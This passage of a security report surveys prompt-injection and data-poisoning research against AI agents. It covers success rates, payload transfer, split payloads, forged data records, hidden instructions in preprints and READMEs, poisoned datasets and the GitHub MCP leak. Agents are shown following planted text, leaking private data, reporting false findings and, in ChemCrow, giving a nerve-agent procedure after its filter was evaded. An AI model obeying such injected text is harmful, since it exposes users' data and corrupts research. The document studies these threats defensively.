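The attack success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scored scenarios, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 (the organisers left out four scenarios from a pilot round). Each participant saw the models under random names, so the models' reputations shouldn't have influenced the attacks. OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta helped design the scenarios, and each had a model in the ranking. Anthropic also proposed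 the competition, and its models ranked as the most resistant, which is a reason to look for the same result in other tests.

These rates understate how often the models took the harmful action, because they count only attempts that also passed the check on the reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those passed the check, which gives the published 8.5%. For Opus 4.5 only 24% passed, so it must have taken the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts. The rate of harmful actions matters more to a laboratory worried about stolen credentials, because the credential has been stolen whether or not the agent mentions it.

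### The coding scenarios

The coding scenarios come closest to a research agent's work. Gray Swan cloned real open-source projects, including TRL and veRL, two libraries that researchers use to train language models by reinforcement learning. Each scenario started partway through a conversation derived from real coding sessions. Participants could add text only where an outsider plausibly could, such as in a code comment, a configuration file or the description of a pull request. For example, an agent fixing a bug might find an instruction to insert a backdoor, or an agent reviewing a pull request might find an instruction to approve it.

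Coding agents obeyed planted instructions in 2.51% of attempts, compared with 3.13% for agents operating a computer through its screen and 4.82% for those calling tools. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that coding agents did better because their test conversations were real and so resembled what the models had seen in safety training. If so, the lower rate should also hold in real coding work, but perhaps not when an agent reads a paper or compares datasets.

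Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *pikit*, found a similar rate by another method. They built a toolkit that pairs 13 ways of wording a payload with 16 carriers, including PDF metadata, code comments and log files, and used it to attack an open-source coding agent called pi, running a model they don't name. Most pairings had never fully worked in earlier tests of a comparable agent, so the researchers concentrated on the nine riskiest. Without added defences, those nine succeeded 6.00% of the time.

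Neither test includes the kind of sabotage in section 2's corruption example. The Arena's harmful actions are always plainly against the user's interest, and Dziemian and colleagues leave subtler ones to future work. A model has much less reason to refuse a routine change of setting, so a payload that asks for one probably succeeds more often than 2.51% of the time.

### Which attacks carry over

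A state that wants to practise in private needs to know whether an attack that works against one model will work against another. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks against all 13 models and two more. The 44 that had worked against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time against each of the other models. Those that had worked against Qwen3 VL 235B, an open-weight model, never worked against Opus 4.5 and worked against Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 1% of the time.

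Practising on a weak open-weight model is poor preparation for attacking a strong one. A state would do better to practise on the strongest model it can rent and then attack a weaker one. It cannot do this if the target laboratory's agents run on an unreleased model that resists injection better than any model on sale. Attacks that had beaten GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 succeeded against Opus 4.5 only 1% to 5% of the time.

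Some payloads worked across scenarios with hardly any changes. One template, which told the model that it was inside a simulation with its own control panel, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A single participant contributed all 63 attacks in that group. Text that imitated the model's own reasoning succeeded most often, at 4.3%, which fits the claim by Ye and colleagues that models judge who is speaking by how the text sounds. But most of the wordings that the organisers classified succeeded between 3% and 4.3% of the time, so no single type of wording explains the successes.

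### Limits of the competition

Unlike a real attacker, participants saw the whole conversation before writing, knew exactly which action the agent had to take, and could watch the agent's response and try again. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn.

That holds for what the attacker knew, but not for skill or persistence. The rates are averages over everyone who entered, including people who had never tried an injection before, and a professional team would do better. Each attack also had only one turn to work, whereas a research agent may read ten documents from the same source in a day. The organisers switched off step-by-step reasoning for all models except Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 and Claude Haiku 4.5. When they tested Kimi K2 both ways, known attacks succeeded against it 30% of the time with reasoning on and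 35% with it off, so the competition may have made some models look weaker than they are in normal use. They also asked vendors to turn off any filters around the models. They ran each attack only once during the competition, and some that succeeded failed when repeated.

### Does a more capable model resist better?

Laboratories will often run research agents on their most capable model, so it would help to know whether more capable models are better at resisting injected instructions. In the Arena the link was weak. Dziemian and colleagues found a correlation of −0.31 between attack success rates and scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. With so few models, chance alone would produce a correlation that strong about three times in ten. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on GPQA Diamond, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5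 Pro and 4.8% against Kimi K2.

The pattern looked clearer within a family, with Opus 4.5 resisting injection better than Sonnet 4.5, and Sonnet 4.5 better than Haiku 4.5. Later families don't all follow it. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result then seen on Gray Swan's benchmark, but came between two earlier models on coding and computer-use tests. Among OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, Sol does best on a professional health benchmark and Luna worst, but Sol gave way to indirect injection slightly more often.

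Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a developer's training methods matter more than a model's capability, and later results are consistent with this. More capable models don't seem much easier to hijack, but a laboratory can't assume that its next model will resist better just because the model is better at research.

### What the latest system cards report

Developers report much lower rates for the successors to the 13 models in the Arena. OpenAI tests its models with GPT-Red, its automated attacker. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reported in August that GPT-Red's indirect attacks succeeded on average 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. OpenAI gives a rate of 0.21% for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports a figure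 from OpenAI that works out at 2.87% for GPT-6 Sol, nearly 14 times Astra's rate.

OpenAI also trains its models against GPT-Red, so these figures partly measure how well each model learned to resist that one attacker. Astra did worse in an outside test by Gray Swan, which ran 1,810 attacks selected from its 2026 competitions. Gray Swan estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed 8.5% of the time against Astra with its safeguards on, and 27.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol.

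Anthropic's cards also include a Gray Swan test. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports an attack success rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts for Claude Opus 5, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's test used 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, according to TechFeed, while Astra's used a different and larger set, so the two cards don't show which model is more resistant. Anthropic developed its benchmark with Gray Swan and the British and American government AI institutes, which makes the attacks less dependent on the developer than GPT-Red's, though Anthropic still chose what to publish.

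In December, Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker that provides more independent figures. It funds the tracker itself and keeps editorial control, but it also sells private testing to AI laboratories, and says it has a published policy on conflicts of interest. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers given 15 attempts compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5%, with Anthropic's models close behind. Open-weight models were compromised far more often: Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time and, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 64.7%. A laboratory that runs its research agents on an open model to save money or keep its data in house takes on a much larger risk of injection.

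Even Gemini 4 may be more vulnerable than these low scores suggest. PromptArmor claims successful attacks on frontier models from every provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon, in *FrontierBreach*, its benchmark of long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor sells security services and has an interest in finding weaknesses, but long tasks are closer to what a research agent does.

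### Coding, browsing and the shape of the test

Much of a research agent's work is coding and browsing, which Claude's system cards report separately. VentureBeat reported that no attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded in 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. For the later Opus 4.8, it reported that an automated attacker from Gray Swan succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts in coding with the model's reasoning on, and on 2.09% with safeguards added. Opus 4.8 may have been easier to attack, or the attacks may have been better, and the two results alone don't show which.

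Models have generally been more vulnerable in browsers. Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts at each of a set of web environments, and reports that attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0% of the time against the bare model and 1.4% with improved safeguards. Opus 4.8 was still much more vulnerable in browsers than in coding. No attacks succeeded against Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic describes injection resistance in coding, computer use and browsing as Opus 5's largest gain in agent safety.

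A score of zero in 129 is impressive but doesn't rule out successful attacks. If the scenarios are a fair sample of browsing tasks, up to about 2.3% of similar tasks could still be vulnerable, by the usual statistical rule of dividing three by the number of trials. The rate could be higher for tasks unlike those in the sample.

In another test in OpenAI's Astra card, OpenAI gave a browsing agent a message board, stored in its browser, that already held instructions to do things like disclose private information. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the board's instructions 52% of the time, compared with 3.77% for GPT-Red's indirect attacks. GPT-6 Astra followed none of the board's instructions. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, and the messages appeared to come from other agents, so the 52% is a poor guide to ordinary browsing. The test does show that a model can resist thousands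 of hostile documents and still obey a message that appears to come from another agent.

### One attempt, ten attempts, a hundred

A low success rate per attempt becomes a high one if the attacker can keep trying. In a Gray Swan benchmark of strong attacks, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attackers succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. In the Arena, only 0.5% of attempts against the same model succeeded. Most of those attempts came from people who were still learning how to attack it, which suggests that the quality of the attacks greatly affects the result.

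| Model | Test | One attempt | More attempts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% in 10; 63% in 100 | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic's card, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% in 200 | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, 1,130 attacks | 0.5% | 5.5% in 15 | TechFeed |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, 1,130 attacks | 0.2% | 2.0% in 15 | TechFeed |
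| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, 1,810 attacks | – | 27.0% in 15 | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan, 1,810 attacks | – | 8.5% in 15 | OpenAI |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan's public tracker | – | 2.3% in 15 | iAfrica |

With safeguards on, the figure for Opus 4.6 after 200 attempts fell from 78.6% to 57.1%.

If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of working, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For Opus 4.5, with *p* at 4.7%, that gives 38% after ten attempts, close to the measured 33.6%. After a hundred attempts it gives 99%, but Gray Swan measured 63%. The attempts weren't independent, because attacks succeed almost at once in some scenarios and never in others, so further attempts are mostly against the hard scenarios.

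A single average does not show how much the risk varies between scenarios. Astra's 8.5% could mean that an attack has about an 8.5% chance of succeeding within 15 attempts in every scenario, or that it nearly always succeeds in one scenario in twelve and never in the rest. The average risk to a user is the same either way, but the second case is much better for an attacker who can look for the weak scenario and return to it.

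### False data that looks trusted

All the tests so far use payloads that contain instructions for the agent. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) instead tested a form of data injection that forges part of the record the agent relies on.

Choi and colleagues divide everything an agent reads while working into trusted and untrusted data. When an agent fetches a GitHub thread, for example, the tool returns each comment with its author's name. The name is trusted because GitHub supplies it, while the comment is untrusted because the commenter writes it. The attacker's text always arrives in the untrusted data. In an ordinary injection, the model treats that text as part of the operator's instructions. In data injection, the model instead treats it as trusted data and continues the user's task using facts the attacker made up.

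The attacker imitates the punctuation that separates records, so that a single comment seems to contain a second comment by somebody else. SQL injection uses a similar trick, but a database responds only to the exact characters. Programs that assemble data for an agent usually neutralise those characters, and a database would then ignore them. A language model often still treats them as boundaries because it infers the structure.

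Choi and colleagues tested the technique on six models. It worked 31.3% to 43.3% of the time on data in JSON, which many tools use, and 33.3% to 100% of the time on the structure of web pages. They also built attacks on real products. In one, against Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent ran commands from a GitHub issue comment that appeared to come from the project's maintainer. In another, a pull request contained a forged tool result, and the agent merged the change without reviewing the actual code. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google acknowledged the reports.

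Current defences are designed almost entirely to stop planted instructions. In these tests, ordinary injection succeeded 0.0% to 0.7% of the time against agents with leading defences, while data injection succeeded up to 50.0% of the time. A good score on the system-card tests therefore doesn't show that an agent would withstand data injection. The attacker must know the format of the data the target agent receives, which is easy to find out for a popular product but harder for a laboratory's private tools.

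The attack forges the source of a statement. It doesn't cover the false papers in section 2's misdirection example, where the authors' names are real and only the finding is false, so tests of forged records can't measure how often an agent would believe a well-written false result.

### Payloads in pieces

Most injection tests also put the whole instruction in one place. In *Divide and Inject*, Lee, Wei and colleagues (2026) split the instruction into two fragments, placed them in a long stretch of ordinary text, and added a cue that told the agent to combine them without revealing what they would say together. They then improved the wording with an automatic search, in which one language model judged how far the agent had got towards the attacker's goal and another rewrote the fragments in response. Each search ran the agent up to 129 times and stopped at the first success.

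The test of split payloads covered seven models, with 81 combinations of user task and attacker's goal for each, in simulated email, GitHub and Slack environments. With about 8,000 tokens of surrounding text, the split payloads reached the attacker's goal in 61.4% of combinations. A similar search that kept the instruction whole reached it in 32.8%. Both figures reflect what a search of up to 129 runs achieved, so neither is directly comparable with the per-attempt rates in the system cards.

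On the four models with the largest gains, split payloads never worked without surrounding text but worked 75.3% of the time with 8,000 tokens of it. Whole instructions worked about as often in short documents (29.3%) as in long ones (25.3%). Split payloads also depended on the automatic search, succeeding only 5.1% of the time without it across the seven models.

Research agents routinely read long documents, so an attacker wouldn't have to arrange the surrounding text. The fragments can also be in different documents. When Lee and colleagues put them in separate tool outputs, the attack succeeded 40.7% of the time, and 47.6% with more text. They had to repeat each fragment three times and add a short passage encouraging the agent to remember related information. A state that controls a paper, its code repository and its documentation site, as in section 2, could split an instruction across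 all three, and someone reviewing any one of them would not find the complete instruction.

The results are uneven. Splitting helped least on GitHub, the environment closest to a research agent's, where split instructions succeeded 59.3% of the time and whole ones 50.8%. Whole instructions worked better there for stealing data. GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI's most recent model in the test, obeyed planted instructions only 8.6% of the time, and never when the fragments were in separate outputs. Lee and colleagues didn't test the largest models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and they didn't ask the agent to hide what it had done. The technique looks dangerous for agents built on small or open models, but for the best models the results so far are only a reason to run the same kind of test.

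### What the rates say about a patient attacker

The success rate per attempt is useful for comparing models on the same test, and it shows that the best models of late 2026 resist known attacks much better than those of a year earlier. It is a poor guide to what a state could do, because a state's attempts would be better than average.

How often its best payload works again matters most to a state attacker. Half or more of the attacks that had succeeded against a Claude or GPT model in the Arena succeeded again when rerun on the same model. An attacker who has searched long enough to find a working payload may therefore have close to an even chance of success when the agent reads it, even if the model resists 99.5% of attempts. This assumes that the agent is doing much the same task as in the attacker's tests, which an outsider can't guarantee, and that the laboratory hasn't changed models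 since.

Finding attacks that work is cheap, at less than five dollars of Arena prize money per success. The organisers found that successes against every model rose roughly in line with attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity, so a small, skilled group produced most of the results. An intelligence service could easily afford to hire a team of that size.

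New kinds of payload could succeed more often than benchmark scores imply, as the split instructions did against several models. Gray Swan builds its benchmarks from attacks that worked on at least one model. It also gives each laboratory the Arena attacks that beat that laboratory's models, along with those that beat open-weight models. A later model may therefore score well partly because its developer trained it on attacks closely related to those in the test. The published tests can't show how much more often a new kind of payload would succeed against Opus 5 or Gemini 4.

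The tests also provide little information about an attacker's risk of getting caught. Section 2 gave the chance that an attacker succeeds before being discovered as *s*/(*s* + *d*), and the tests measure *s* much more carefully than *d*. The Arena's concealment scores can be used to estimate this chance roughly. If a user noticed every time an agent took the harmful action but failed the check on its final reply, an attacker would get a concealed success before a discovery about 24% of the time against Opus 4.5 and 53% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both figures would be lower if agents that refused the payload warned the user, and higher if users only skimmed the final report.

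## Experiments with doctored papers and project documents

Most of the payloads in section 3 were in emails, web pages and code. Research agents also read whole papers, setup instructions and datasets, and researchers have doctored all of these to test how AI readers respond. Some authors had already doctored their own papers for their own benefit.

### Hidden orders in real preprints

In July 2025 the news outlet Nikkei Asia reported that 17 preprints on arXiv contained hidden instructions telling AI tools to review them favourably. Many academics now use chatbots to help with peer review. The instructions were typically in white text on a white page, or in letters too small to see. The preprints' authors worked at 14 institutions in eight countries, including Japan, South Korea and China, according to *The Hidden Influence* (Melo, 2025), a post on a security company's blog.

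In *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, Lin (2025) counted 18 such manuscripts that month and treated the number as a lower bound. Ten contained only a demand for a positive review, and seven of those used identical wording. Melo found more by searching arXiv for one stock phrase, which works only if the attacker copied somebody else's wording. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, an overview from September 2026, still cites Lin's 18, which suggests that nobody has published a better count.

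Two papers on Lin's list carried the instruction in their first version, which their arXiv identifiers date to January 2025, so it had been public for about five months when Nikkei reported the practice. Placing a payload on arXiv and keeping it unnoticed for a while, the first and last of the six steps in section 1, evidently takes no special skill. The counts don't show whether any reviewer's chatbot followed the instruction.

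*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences, responded by classing hidden instructions to language models as research misconduct for 2026. ICML, another main conference, responded with a policy that lets reviewers use models that meet its privacy requirements. A misconduct rule deters researchers who care about their reputations but does little against an intelligence service using a front company.

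Conference organisers can also hide instructions in papers. In *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*, Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025) proposed hiding an instruction in each submission that makes a model add a specific phrase to its review, so that organisers can identify reviewers who had a model write the review. Hidden text in a reviewer's copy of a paper may therefore come from the conference rather than the author.

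### How AI reviewers responded

A chatbot that praises a paper after reading an order to praise it might have praised it anyway, so experiments need a baseline. *Publish to Perish* (2025) first had GPT-4o review two papers that ICLR had rejected, five times each, before adding any hidden text. According to the summary in *ChatGPT: Excellent Paper! Accept It* (2025), Keuper tested hidden instructions on 1,000 ICLR papers and found that many models lean towards acceptance even without them.

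In one of the best-known experiments, researchers hid instructions in 100 real computer-science papers and uploaded them to ChatGPT and Gemini through the ordinary websites, as a reviewer would. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Peer Review* (2025), a first-hand account by one of the researchers, reports that over 5,600 trials, ChatGPT followed the instructions 78% of the time and Gemini 86%.

Those figures average over very different requests. An order to write an enthusiastic review worked on ChatGPT about 93% of the time, but the account compares the results with human reviews of the same papers, not with the chatbots' own reviews of clean copies, so ChatGPT would probably have written some of those enthusiastic reviews anyway. The other requests are better evidence, because a chatbot wouldn't carry them out unprompted. An order to refuse to write any review worked 80% of the time on ChatGPT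 and 90% on Gemini, and an order to insert a marked phrase worked about 90% of the time on both. An order to write a harsh review worked 53% of the time on ChatGPT and 79% on Gemini.

Li, Xiong and colleagues ran a similar test on newer models, with a better baseline. They gave 12 models 898 papers from NeurIPS and ICLR, once clean and once with a hidden sentence demanding a positive review. A special font made the sentence look like a harmless notice, but software that extracted the text got the instruction. Among the papers that each model had scored below 8 out of 10 when clean, they counted how many rose to 8 or more with the hidden sentence.

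The results differed widely between models. The hidden sentence lifted 70.89% of these papers to a score of at least 8 with Gemini 3 Flash, 67.30% with GPT-4o mini and 1.78% with GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 grades harshly, so 8 is harder to reach, but the sentence raised its score by any amount for only 9.5% of papers. Claude Haiku 4.5 also mostly resisted the hidden sentence.

Li, Xiong and colleagues tested all 12 models with the most familiar wording, a command to ignore previous instructions. If Ye and colleagues are right that models resist by recognising known attacks, GPT-5.4's low rate may not hold for a new wording. Li, Xiong and colleagues tried other wordings only on Gemini 3 Flash. There, wording mattered more than any other factor, and the best variant worked nearly every time.

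An attacker can't tell from these studies which method will work. In the 100-paper experiment, payloads worked better near the start of a document, whereas Gemini 3 Flash followed them most often when they came at the end. The same hidden sentence raised GPT-4o mini's score to 8 or more for 94.1% of its low-scoring papers from one conference but only 25.8% from another.

None of these models had any tools. The nearest equivalent in a laboratory is an agent that reads the week's preprints and recommends which methods to try, where a manipulated recommendation wastes an experiment. An attacker could also use hidden text to request something much more valuable, such as a password, from an agent with a shell. But these success rates probably don't carry over to that case, because a request for a password, unlike a request for praise, doesn't look like part of reviewing.

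An author can also influence an AI reviewer without giving it any instruction. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* describes an experiment that kept a paper's evidence fixed and repeatedly reworded its presentation in response to an AI reviewer's comments. This succeeded 75.1% of the time across three reviewer models and raised scores by an average of 1.21 points on a ten-point scale. In another experiment, BadScientist, AI reviewers gave favourable assessments to generated papers that were not based on real experiments. Such papers could help a state that tried the misdirection route in section 2, since an agent surveying the field for a laboratory may be no better than an AI reviewer at spotting them.

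### The chemistry agent

In *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks* (February 2025), Li, Zhou and colleagues tested planted papers on agents built for science, including PaperQA, which answers questions from a collection of scientific documents. They built a database of more than 10,000 documents containing chemical recipes and added one that supposedly gave the best way to make a well-known compound. When asked how best to make it, PaperQA retrieved the planted document in all 100 trials.

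That measures retrieval under easy conditions, since the planted document made exactly the claim that the question asked about. The more alarming result came from ChemCrow, an agent that plans chemical syntheses. When a user asked how to make a medicine and the database contained a malicious paper, ChemCrow returned a procedure for a nerve agent. In related trials, the researchers got past its safeguards by using a less familiar name for the dangerous substance, which points to a weak filter more than a weakness to planted documents.

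A person still has to read ChemCrow's answer and do the chemistry, and a competent chemist might notice the problem. A machine-learning agent that writes a method from a paper into the code and starts the job skips that check. However, a bad training recipe wastes money and time rather than endangering lives.

Li, Zhou and colleagues also attacked Anthropic's early Computer Use agent through posts on Reddit. When the agent reached a malicious site through a Reddit post, it gave away the user's card details in all 10 trials. When the researchers sent it straight to the same site, it refused all 10 times. Ten trials is a small sample, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. The Reddit route also got the agent to download and run an unknown program in all 10 trials. If agents still trust links more when they come from a familiar platform, attackers would gain the same advantage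 from arXiv, GitHub and Hugging Face.

The best current models refuse most crude orders of this kind (see the rates in section 3). Later experiments with research agents have moved towards false information, which contains no order for a model to refuse.

### Setup steps in a README

Agents have to follow some instructions in READMEs to install software. *You Told Me to Do It* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 500 README files from different GitHub projects, 100 for each of Java, Python, C, C++ and JavaScript. The researchers wrote a malicious instruction by hand into the requirements or setup section of each file. It looked like a normal step, such as synchronising files or uploading a configuration, but following it would send the user's private data to an outside server.

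Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* reports that agents running Claude, GPT and Gemini models followed such instructions in up to 85% of cases. Direct commands worked about 84% of the time, and polite suggestions worked less often. The programming language and the instruction's position in the file made little difference. Instructions placed on a page two links away from the README worked in about 91% of tests.

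These rates are far above the 2.51% that Dziemian and colleagues measured for coding agents in the Arena, partly because 85% is the highest rate and not an average. The task also differs, because a payload in the Arena had to divert the agent from the user's request, whereas here the user asked the agent to set up the project and the payload was one of the setup steps. A model trained to distrust instructions in documents has no obvious reason to distrust this one, unless it checks whether an installation needs to upload private files.

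People did no better. Fifteen participants each reviewed three of the doctored files and flagged anything unusual, but none identified the attack. In 40% of the reviews, they commented on grammar or wording. Having a person skim the README before the agent follows it therefore offers little protection, and none if the instruction is on a linked page.

The theft example in section 2 used almost the same request, which that section judged would probably fail because the model had to agree to it. The README results suggest the model is much more likely to agree than section 2 assumed. The main obstacle is then the network, because the data still has to get out. A research agent's machine also holds more worth stealing than a test machine does. If the agent copies the setup steps into a job script, the malicious step runs again with every job.

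### One web page and a search tool

An agent can leak data without a shell. *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* (2025) describes an agent that could search the web and a company's internal documents. The researchers hid instructions in a blog post, in white text on a white background, to find a secret in the internal documents and send it to the attacker's server. The agent sent it with its search tool, since a request for a web page can carry information in the address.

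The researchers made 1,068 attempts on each model, combining different templates with rewordings and disguises. Help Net Security's *AI agents can leak company data through simple web searches* reports that some models consistently followed the hidden text, while those from some providers resisted nearly every attempt. Larger models weren't reliably safer. The models are from 2025 or earlier, and section 3 covers how much their successors have improved.

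The design of the agent still matters, however good the model is. In this experiment, letting one agent read both the web and a private repository was enough for a leak, so such an agent isn't safe just because it can't run code. Letting it run code and start jobs gives an attacker more to ask for and more ways to send out the result.

### False datasets and research agents

Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026), in *Distributed Denial of Science*, came closest to testing the kind of agent that a laboratory would use. They gave research questions to three coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code (running Opus 4.7), OpenAI's Codex (GPT-5.5) and Google's Gemini CLI (Gemini 3.1 Pro), and left them to find data, analyse it and write up their conclusions. The researchers altered a real dataset on each topic, for example by adding rows or inventing variables with misleading relationships, and wrote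 a description to match, but planted no instructions aimed at the agents. They put the false versions on GitHub, Hugging Face, Kaggle or the Open Science Framework, where the agents would find them. The repositories were private, but the researchers altered the sites' responses to make the repositories look public to the agents.

In 450 runs covering five topics, the agents retrieved the false dataset 84.22% of the time. In 49.56% of runs, the final report presented the false finding with no warning or caveat. Gemini did this most often (62.0% of its runs), followed by Claude (55.3%) and Codex (31.3%). The agents flagged the manipulation in 6% of all runs.

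For each topic, the researchers made one dataset that contradicted the true finding and another that exaggerated it. Both kinds misled the agents about equally often, so the agents weren't simply answering from prior knowledge. In some reports, the agents credited the false dataset with strengths its description never mentioned, such as coming from a study registered in advance. In others, they criticised the genuine dataset. More careful prompts made the manipulation succeed less often but did not make the agents better at noticing it. Gyevnár and colleagues think the prompts changed which dataset an agent picked up.

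In a second set of 450 runs, the researchers gave some agents an audit procedure that checked where a dataset came from and how it compared with related ones. None of the runs with the audit ended in an unqualified false conclusion, although 40% still used the poisoned data.

The topics were social questions, such as hiring discrimination and the safety of self-driving cars, rather than machine learning. A laboratory comparing training methods usually starts from well-known datasets with thousands of users, which a new dataset would have more trouble displacing, so the high retrieval rate may overstate the risk for such a laboratory. But the agents in this test already wrote and ran code, inside isolated containers. On a cluster, an agent that accepted a false finding might next start an expensive training run based on it. The researchers also used misleading data-loading code, and a hostile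 attacker could write such code to do other harm as well.

### False literature and invented yardsticks

Other researchers have tested planted articles on agents that survey a subject and write a report. In *FORGE*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the open-source agent gpt-researcher with older OpenAI models. For each of 25 questions, they wrote five documents that together built a false argument. In each document, they started from an uncontroversial premise and reasoned to one step of the argument, citing the conclusions of the earlier documents. The agent then seemed to have several sources that agreed.

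To measure the effect, they extracted 30 claims from each report and checked which matched a claim in the planted documents. They weighted each claim from 4, for a checkable fact, to 8, for a statement that frames the whole topic. The score is the total weight of the matching claims divided by the total weight of all 30. With all five documents competing against real search results, the score averaged 26.4%. Some of the matches may be the harmless premises, so the weighted share of false claims is probably lower.

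One planted document did little, and the effect depended on the agent retrieving several that supported each other. The attack had the least effect on questions that asked the agent to compare methods, at 14.2%, against 35.1% for forecasts of trends. That is mildly reassuring for machine-learning research, where comparing methods is much of the work. When the agent did more rounds of searching, about the same share of the report matched the planted claims. However, claims that appeared as a slant in a short run appeared as plain facts in a longer one, which would make them harder for a reader checking the report to spot.

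Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Deep Research Agents*, directly compared an injected instruction with false information. They built an offline collection of web pages about 20 kinds of consumer product, with five invented brands of each, one of which was best by the usual criteria. An agent read pages over three rounds of searching, then wrote a report and named a top pick. With no attack, it chose the best brand every time. The attacker could add three pages and wanted the third-best brand to be the top pick.

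| What the attacker's three pages did | Target named top pick, well-covered topic | Target named top pick, thinly covered topic |
|---|---|---|
| Praised the target as the best overall | 0% | 6% |
| Praised it and told AI assistants to rank it first | 5% | 1% |
| Introduced an invented measure on which it did best | 16% | 28% |

Each figure covers 100 runs on three models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. The agents read the pages of praise in every run but still sided with the majority of sources. The invented measure avoided this obstacle because the other pages didn't mention it and so didn't contradict it. One planted page gave the usual verdict but added that reviewers often overlook this measure. In most runs, the agent then searched for the measure by name. On well-covered topics, the agent first found the attacker's pages about the measure through these follow-up searches in 53%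 of runs. On thinly covered topics, its opening searches had already found them in 82% of runs. A detector that looks for instructions to AI flagged none of these pages.

The three models resisted praise and commands about equally well, but differed in how well they resisted the invented measure. On thinly covered topics, the measure swayed Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash in 47.5% of runs and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in 7.5%. DeepSeek's reports all mentioned the measure but rarely based the ranking on it, which is roughly how a good researcher would treat an unfamiliar benchmark.

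Consumer products are very different from optimisers, but the attack would suit machine learning well. Researchers often publish new benchmarks, so an invented one would look ordinary. The attack also worked best on questions that few sources cover, which almost by definition include a laboratory's newest ones. A state that wanted to steer a rival towards a poor method could publish a benchmark that favours that method, without making any false claim about the method's other results.

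An attacker may not need to create new pages. Luo and colleagues describe an attack called WARP, in which changing about 13 words on one popular user-editable page was enough. The page turned up in 57% to 76% of research runs, and reports cited it in 38% to 51%. For a research agent, the equivalent would be a reply in a well-known troubleshooting thread.

Luo and colleagues reviewed 34 studies of research and search agents and found none that had planted sources for a commercial product on the open web and followed the attack through to the finished report. None of the experiments above let an agent start jobs on a real cluster. That access might help an agent resist some of these attacks, because it could run competing methods and see which works instead of having to decide which source to believe. It could check a false paper or a rigged benchmark this way, if the check were worth the computing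 time. A false dataset is harder to catch, because an agent that reruns the analysis on the same data will get the same wrong answer.

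## Demonstrations against deployed coding and repository agents

Security researchers have also attacked agents that customers already use to read issues, review code and set up projects. In each case below, the payload was text that an outsider could write. The researchers mostly targeted their own accounts and repositories.

### An issue on a public project

GitHub's MCP server lets an agent work with repositories through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools. Heise's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the agent can also see the user's private repositories, because the user connects the server to their own account.

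*GitHub MCP Exploited*, published by the Zurich security company Invariant Labs on 26 May 2025, shows how an outsider could exploit an agent's access to private repositories. The researchers set up an account with several private repositories and a public one for a Pac-Man game, then filed an issue on the game. The issue praised the project, complained that its author was little known, and asked for a chapter about the author based on the README files of all their repositories. The user then asked Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to look at the game's open issues. The agent read the private repositories and put what it found into a pull request on the public one, where anyone could read about the user's private projects, salary and plan to move to South America.

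In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for this combination of access to private data, exposure to hostile instructions, and a way to send data out. Invariant Labs argued that GitHub could not fix the problem with a server patch because the server's code had no flaw. Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* notes that careful checking would prevent the attack, but the researchers suspected that many users choose "always allow" and stop checking.

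### Strangers' text in automated workflows

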